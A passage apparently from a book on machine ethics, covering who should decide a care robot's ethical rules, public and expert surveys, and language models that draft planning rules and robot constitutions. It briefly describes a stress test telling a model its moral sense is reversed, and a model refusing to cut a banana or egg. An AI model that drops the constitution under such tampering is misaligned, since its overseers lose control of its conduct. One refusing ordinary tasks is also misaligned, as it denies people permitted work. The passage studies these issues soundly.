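If the robot uses several approaches, somebody also has to decide how to settle disagreements between them. Suppose an older woman is learning to sort her pills, has made several mistakes and is about to give up. The robot could tell her that she is doing well. A utilitarian might allow the lie if it keeps her practising, and a Kantian would normally forbid it. If the robot follows the majority of theories, the result depends on which theories the engineer has included, and two versions of utilitarianism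 will outnumber one Kantian theory. If it weighs the theories instead, somebody has to choose the weights, and an engineer without ethical training is no better placed to do that than to choose a single theory.

Segerdahl thinks Gordon's advice is wise but suspects ethical expertise can be a pitfall too. Experts who disagree about the right theory still tend to assume that some theory determines what a moral decision is, and this confidence can silence other people's legitimate questions. In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank make a related complaint about AI developers who want clear ethical rules or outside guidance from ethics "experts" to speed up adoption or create trust. They believe this approach tends to turn ethics into one more piece of technical implementation.

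### Knowing what is right and having the right to decide

Even if the ethicists agreed, they might not be the right people to decide. A doctor usually knows more than a patient about a drug, but a competent adult may still refuse to take it. Similarly, an ethicist may explain better than anybody why privacy matters, but that may not entitle them to decide whether a robot can enter somebody else's bedroom.

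An engineer has no better claim to decide for other people. The Swiss experts who didn't want their own morals in the car's software seem to have understood this. They doubted their own knowledge, but even an engineer with a doctorate in ethics would still be deciding for pedestrians who had never heard of them.

Whose judgement a robot should follow depends on who will bear the consequences. A resident can decide whether the robot waits for an invitation to enter their private room. If two residents share the room, neither can decide alone, and the other residents should have no vote. The boulder scenario is harder because the passenger and the pedestrian want opposite things and can't negotiate before the crash. Carmakers sell to passengers and have much less reason to consider pedestrians, which is a good reason to leave that rule to a regulator or legislature that answers to both.

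The right of affected people to decide how a robot behaves has limits, because they may choose badly. Passengers might vote for cars that always protect passengers, and residents might let a robot ignore somebody they dislike. Ethicists can help find those limits. They can point out that a rule treats one resident worse than another for no reason, or that it contradicts something the same people agreed to a week earlier. If the residents still want the rule after hearing the ethicist's advice, and it harms nobody who was left out of the decision, they can keep it.

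*Formalizing ethical principles within AI systems* (Poszler, Portmann and Lütge, 2024) presents experts' opinions for and against translating ethical principles into code. According to the paper, existing work has focused mainly on technical implementation and has left open many questions about the consequences for society. One reason to put a rule in a formal model is that the people entitled to decide can then have it explained, tested and changed, which is difficult with a habit that nurses have never put into words. But a formal rule can also settle a dispute that nobody had the authority to settle, and the same software may then apply it in hundreds of nursing homes.

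### Asking the public and asking ethicists

For *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) sought guidance on deception by surveying 100 ordinary adults online and 22 ethics experts about two situations. In the first, an older adult was learning to sort pills, where mistakes can be fatal. In the second, a child was playing Connect Four, and the other player could lose on purpose or let the child cheat. Each learner was frustrated and had made either one mistake or many.

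The adults said what they thought was right, while the experts had to say what five ethical frameworks would recommend: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. The experts answered "uncertain" 22% of the time for the pills and 38% of the time for the board game. An engineer who has to put the same theories into a planner should expect at least as much trouble working out what they imply.

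When the learners had made many mistakes, the adults were significantly less willing to allow deception over pills than in the game. The experts' answers showed the same pattern under every framework except social justice theory. When the learners had made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care.

The p-values for the experts show how few people these results depend on. The test counts only those who would allow deception in one situation but not in the other. If n people differ in this way and all of them lean in the same direction, the exact p-value is

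p = 2 · (1/2)ⁿ

Chen and colleagues report p = 0.03125 for the ethics of care, which corresponds to six experts answering in the same direction, and p = 0.0625 for Kantian ethics, which corresponds to five. One more such answer would have made the Kantian result significant too, so the apparent difference between the two frameworks means very little.

The survey also can't show whether experts and the public disagree, because the public gave their own opinions while the experts gave only their readings of five ethical theories. An expert who thinks Kant was wrong about lying would still have reported the Kantian answer.

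*A Robot Ethics Dilemma* asks whether a robot should follow public opinion or ethics experts. Public opinion may reflect only common practice, and it can vary between cultures and over time. Experts also disagree, and it is hard to say who counts as one. The project used philosophy professors who taught ethics, which its researchers admit is imperfect because such professors may know nothing about robots. The researchers also point out that some people prefer comfort to honesty, so a robot that follows strict ethical norms may treat people in a way they don't want.

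They suggest relying on the answers that both groups share, arguing that agreement makes an answer more likely to be right. That is reasonable if the two groups make different mistakes. In the experiments on order and wording, though, philosophers and other people usually shifted in the same direction and by about the same amount. If both groups had read the same misleading question, their agreement would be weak evidence that their answer was right.

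Where people can't agree, the researchers would let the robot do something that at least some of them consider reasonable, provided the stakes are low. This works if, for example, half of the public thinks a robot should let a child win a board game and the other half doesn't, because either choice does little harm. But the rule would also let the robot's owner pick whichever answer was convenient, so somebody would still have to decide which stakes count as low.

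### Rules for a patient who refuses her medicine

Another group of researchers, acting as developers, tried to get a care robot's rules directly from a survey. They described a patient called Annie who refuses her medicine, and told participants which of eight conditions she would have without it, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, 223 people in the United States chose which of 12 actions the robot could permissibly take. Six of the actions affected Annie's privacy, from doing nothing to texting a list of people she had no control over. The other six affected her autonomy, from accepting her decision to restraining her and forcibly giving her the medicine.

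In about half of the 96 combinations of a condition and an action, more than 75% of participants agreed. The researchers derived five rules:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain a patient.
- It should always do something if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
- If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and tell the doctor or a person the patient trusts.
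- If the condition is less severe, it should not restrict the patient's freedom.

The ban on restraint applied to all eight conditions, which fits Gordon's suggestion that people agree most easily on what a robot must not do. The first rule goes against some specialists, who have argued that repeating a request already violates a patient's autonomy, a view the participants didn't share. Neither side can settle the matter for an engineer, who still needs to know whether "repeat" means asking once at lunchtime or every two minutes until Annie gives in.

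The survey is quick and cheap, and anybody can see where the rules came from. Its weakness is the choice of respondents, who were online workers with a median age of 34, few of them in health care. As a group, they have no more right than an ethicist to decide what happens to Annie, though some may need a care robot when they are old. They also disagreed considerably about how seriously the actions invaded her privacy. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), agreement between their rankings was only 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy.

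Even a large majority has limited weight here. If 80% of people think the robot may tell Annie's doctor, she may be one of the other 20%, and it is her medical information. The developers could still use the results, but in a different way for each rule. They could apply the ban on force to everybody, because almost nobody wanted an exception and a mistake could injure somebody. They could make the rule about whom to tell a default that the robot explains to each patient on the first day, so that Annie can choose her sister instead of her doctor before she refuses a pill.

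## Language models that draft ethical rules for planners

A survey like the one about Annie takes time to design and run. A language model, a program that produces text from a written request, can draft a dozen rules for the same robot within a minute, give a reason for each and write the planning code. The engineer then has to review rules that already look finished.

### From a list of principles to two plans

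Zhong and colleagues' prototype, Principles2Plan, divides this work into four pages. On the first page, the user uploads two PDDL files, one for the available actions and one for the objects, starting situation and goal. The user also describes the starting situation and any assumptions in words, lists principles such as privacy or beneficence (doing good), and picks a language model.

The second page shows the drafted rules with the reasoning behind them. The user can add, delete or rewrite rules, and then sets the levels from 1 to 5 for their ethical features, which can count for or against an action.

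For the medicine robot, one drafted rule might treat entering without an answer as intrusive, and another might treat leaving a patient without medicine as neglectful. Suppose each rule's level becomes a penalty of the same size. With intrusion at 4 and neglect at 3, the robot goes away when a patient doesn't answer, but if the user swaps the two numbers, it walks in. With two clicks, the user has then settled a conflict between privacy and beneficence for every patient, and for every drug unless the files distinguish insulin from vitamins.

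On the third page, the user reviews code the language model wrote from the rules. The code is in PDDL-Ethical, which Jedwabny introduced in a 2022 doctoral thesis as an extension of PDDL for ethical rules. Software translates the code into ordinary PDDL with action costs, and the last page shows the plans with and without the rules.

| Job | What the language model does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
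| Choosing | Nothing | Names the principles |
| Interpreting | Drafts the rules | Edits the rules and ranks their features |
| Encoding | Writes the PDDL-Ethical code | Corrects the code |
| Checking | Gives reasons for each rule | Compares the rules, the code and the two plans |

When a language model drafts ethical rules for a planner, choosing the ethical requirements is the only task left entirely to the engineer. Interpreting them changes most, because an engineer who would once have had to decide what privacy means when a robot reaches a closed door can now accept the model's definition without considering any other. Checking takes more work, because the engineer has to check the model's interpretation as well as the code.

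The two plans help with this because a person can judge a plan without reading PDDL, but they cover only one situation. If the user tests the medicine robot on an afternoon delivery, a rule that permits the night visit and a rule that forbids it lead to the same plan.

### What a similarity of 0.82 measures

Zhong and colleagues report that a DeepSeek language model with 70 billion parameters achieved an average similarity of 0.82 for the rules and a success rate of 82.2% for the code. According to *Machine Ethics*, a web page about the underlying research, the tests covered nine scenarios, and the code succeeded "with minimal manual edits".

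The similarity score comes from Sentence-BERT, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual score for two lists u and v is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. Consider two rules:

- The robot may enter if the patient has agreed.
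- The robot may enter unless the patient has objected.

Two rules with the same subject and most of the same words would probably get a high similarity score, even if one keeps the robot out when the patient is asleep and the other lets it in. A high score also means only that a rule resembles the text it is compared with, presumably a rule that the researchers thought suitable. If that rule was poor, a better one would score lower.

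The success rate for code can include code that runs perfectly but encodes the wrong rule. The user has to catch such mistakes on the third page, which requires knowledge of PDDL that most intended users don't have. Zhong and colleagues report no user study, so we don't know how often users would notice a bad rule or a faulty line of code. They call their figures promising but "not exceptional". The language model they used dates from early 2025, and newer ones would probably write better code.

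### How well language models encode constraints

In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can encode a planning problem with an added one-sentence constraint. None of the constraints were ethical, but some had the form of an ethical rule, such as "a robot that moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards." There were 100 problems about rearranging blocks and 100 about finding a coin in a house. Software ran every resulting plan in a correct, human-written version of the task.

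The table gives the percentage of correct plans for Gemini-3-Flash, generally the strongest language model in a later version of the paper. The ranges cover different ways of requesting the code.

| Formal language | Blocks | Blocks with constraint | Coin | Coin with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL | 97 | 60–76 | 88–91 | 52–57 |
| PDDL3 | 95–100 | 58–74 | 92–99 | 45–62 |
| SMT | 42–53 | 22–31 | 64–82 | 40–48 |
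| Temporal logic | – | – | 97 | 36 |

PDDL3 is a later version of PDDL with its own syntax for constraints. SMT code states the whole problem as formulas for a satisfiability checker, the kind of program that finds faults in SLEEC rules. Despite its constraint syntax, PDDL3 was no better than PDDL overall, and accuracy with temporal logic, which is also designed for constraints, fell from 97% to 36%. Huang and colleagues suspect that language models have seen too little PDDL3 in training.

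Writing the task first and adding the constraint afterwards raised accuracy in PDDL from 60% to 74% on the blocks tasks, and a chance to correct errors raised it to 76%. An engineer could add an ethical requirement in the same way, although the method didn't help with every formal language or every language model.

One of the most common mistakes in PDDL was leaving out a fact that the constraint needed, like "invited" in the first version of the medicine robot's task. The language models also relied on the meaning of the words. When the researchers replaced all the names with nonsense, Gemini-3-Flash still solved every problem that had no constraint, but its accuracy at writing the code in one step for problems with constraints fell from 60% to 31%.

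The instructions for temporal logic contain a trap that engineers could easily copy. They tell the language model to encode "The agent must visit the bathroom before visiting the bedroom" as

¬bedroom U bathroom

This is reasonable if the agent has to visit the bathroom anyway. But a language model that follows the same pattern for "The robot must be invited before it enters" will write ¬inside U invited, which is false if the patient never answers, even when the robot stays outside.

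A correct plan also doesn't prove that the code is right, because the plan may satisfy the constraint by luck. Huang and colleagues examined 20 samples, found no such cases and concluded that the rate was negligible. Twenty is a small sample for that conclusion, because even if one correct plan in ten were lucky, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 12% of the time.

Newer systems let the language model test and revise its code. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes PDDL, checks the syntax and runs a planner. A second language model then reviews the plan. It is given the task description and the plan but not the code, and can flag errors such as the robot trying to move a ring from underneath another one. The system produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 45.3% for the best earlier method of this kind. Without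 the reviewer, the figure was 69%.

These problems had no ethical constraints, and the result depended heavily on the language model. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 89.6% of the problems, while Llama 4 Scout solved none. Nine of DeepSeek's 11 failures produced a plan that didn't work in the actual task. An engineer would notice a missing plan, but would have to read these nine plans carefully to see that anything was wrong.

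Encoding is therefore becoming much less of an obstacle. But even if a language model encodes "enter unless the patient has objected" correctly, the robot will still enter when the patient is asleep and does not want a visitor.

### Robot constitutions

The largest comparison of machine-written and human-written robot rules comes from Google DeepMind. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated "constitutions", which are lists of plain English rules that a language model consults before a robot acts.

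The process started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A language model suggested something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The language model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones. Other steps merged overlapping rules and searched for cases where a rule gave the wrong result. For example, a robot forbidden to injure humans could refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the software amended the rule to let the robot minimise harm.

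To test a constitution, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether various instructions violated it, and compared the answers with people's judgements of whether the instructions were undesirable. In a second test, they told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it still had to obey the constitution. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched people's judgements.

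| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Nine rules from the AI company Anthropic | 559 | 86.4 | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| A researcher's "good person" rule, with one machine amendment | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 machine-written rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| 128 machine-written rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

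The machine-written rules had the highest averages, mainly because rules that spell everything out score better on the reversed test. That detail is useful if someone has tampered with the robot. In normal use, the longest constitution beat the Three Laws by only 2.6 percentage points, and a short rule that a person wrote and the software amended did better than both.

The comparison also favours the generated rules. Asimov wrote his laws for short stories in which they go wrong, whereas the generated rules came from the same kind of edited scenes as part of the test. Rules that an engineer had spent a day writing for a particular kitchen would be a stronger comparison, but Sermanet and colleagues didn't include any.

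They urge people to review a constitution carefully before using it. The longest has roughly 50,000 words, so just reading it once would take over three hours, and checking for conflicts between rules would take longer. Amendments can also make a constitution worse overall, even if a reviewer approves each one because it fixes a real problem. Ten rounds of amendments raised the average for one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 81.3%, but lowered it for the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

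A constitution also leaves much of the interpretation until the robot is working. In a demonstration, the language model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it considered the egg a living thing. The researchers regard this as a moral question on which people disagree. With a planner, an engineer would have to decide about eggs in advance, which is more work but lets other people see the decision before the robot is used.

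*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tested similar constitutions on questions that human voters had disagreed on. The generated constitutions matched the winning answer 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 79% for the language model alone. That agreement is impressive, but it doesn't help a patient like Annie if she voted for a different answer.

### What a draft adds and what it misses

A smaller study comes closer to an engineer's situation, though it concerned ordinary software rather than robots. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared ethical requirements drafted by a language model with those from interviews of about half an hour. Each interviewee had spent one or three years developing the system they were asked about. One system detected fake reviews in Arabic, and the other translated Saudi Sign Language into text. The language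 model worked in four roles, one of which was to criticise the requirements on ethical grounds.

The interviews produced eight requirements for the first system and 13 for the second. The drafts included seven of the eight and seven of the 13. They also added four relevant requirements for the first system and 12 for the second, such as letting users opt out and having a plan for security incidents. The interviewees had missed these even though they knew their systems well and worked through cards with ethical topics.

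The four roles may not be necessary. A single request to the same language model also covered 14 of the 21 requirements from the interviews, although it added fewer new ones. In the paper's table, both approaches cover two thirds of the requirements, which doesn't match the 81% for the four roles and 75% for the single request given in its conclusion.

Both kinds of draft missed one of the most basic rules of research ethics, that everybody who provides data for the sign-language system must sign a consent form. The drafts also varied from run to run. One asked for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, which an engineer from another country might not have thought of, but other runs didn't consistently include this requirement.

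Yamani and colleagues see an advantage in the drafts' replacing vague words with numbers. One draft required a reply within 72 hours to anyone whose genuine review the system had flagged as fake. A tester can check that, but nobody had asked the reviewers or the shop owners whether three days was acceptable. Elsewhere, the language model left a placeholder for people to fill in, without any instructions about when to do so. For ethical thresholds, a placeholder is much better than an invented number, because the engineer can't finish the rule without making the decision or asking someone with the right to make it.

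### Reviewing what a language model has written

Language models can also explain faults in rules that people have written. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that does this for SLEEC rules. When a checker finds a conflict, it outputs only a sequence of events and time steps. The tool turns this into a description of the situation, names the rules responsible and suggests two repairs.

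Two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology tried it on rules for a home-care robot and a forest-monitoring drone. The researchers had planted faults in the rules, and each group had 25 minutes per task.

| Rules | Help from the language model | Faults resolved | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Home-care robot | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
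| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |

Both groups worked with the language model first and then without it. Practice should have helped them on the second task, which makes the difference more convincing, though they may also have been tired by then. The study measured whether the faults disappeared, not whether the repairs were good, and one permitted type of suggestion was to remove a rule. Participants said they felt more confident with the tool, but in the capture-the-flag experiments, people's confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

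No study appears to have asked engineers without ethical training to review machine-drafted ethical rules. In a related study, *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people made 120 assessments of specifications that language models had drafted from food-safety regulations. They rated the specifications highly for clarity and completeness, even though their comments revealed omitted clauses and invented details. Reviewers who see only the draft may well judge it complete if it is clear.

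The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. People using Principles2Plan may also leave wrong rules uncorrected, because accepting a rule takes no effort, while correcting one can mean rewriting the rule and then checking new code.

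Fluent writing adds to the problem. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people trust an answer more if it is long, fluent and seems human. Participants missed some errors even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports evidence that language models worsen the inspection of requirements.

The reasons given with each rule might not protect the engineer either. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, and that they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. An engineer can easily check an explanation that two time limits overlap, but would have to ask patients whether they like a robot to come straight in after knocking.

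Some safeguards don't depend on the reviewer's alertness. *RoboCritics* (2026) found that separate checking programs, built with expert advice, detected more safety-critical errors in machine-written robot programs than a language model given only instructions to check. But no single kind of check is enough. In *AuXSpec* (2026), 14 test problems had errors in their specifications, and human review and formal proof both found the error in only three of them.

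Whether a language model's draft does more good than harm probably depends on what the engineer asks for. A bad rule that gets past the reviewer becomes part of the robot, whereas a bad example only wastes a minute. An engineer could write the rule first, then ask the model for 20 visits that G (inside → invited) permits but a patient might resent. If 19 are silly but one is a visit at three in the morning, the request was still useful. The engineer can then ask the patient about that visit, and neither of them needs to know logic to discuss it.

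Engineers should also list their own cases before they read the language model's, because people who use an automated aid tend to miss problems that it doesn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on AI less if they have to decide before they see its answer. The developer of the sign-language system thought of the consent form in a half-hour interview, but might not have done so after reading a draft of 28 requirements that didn't mention it.
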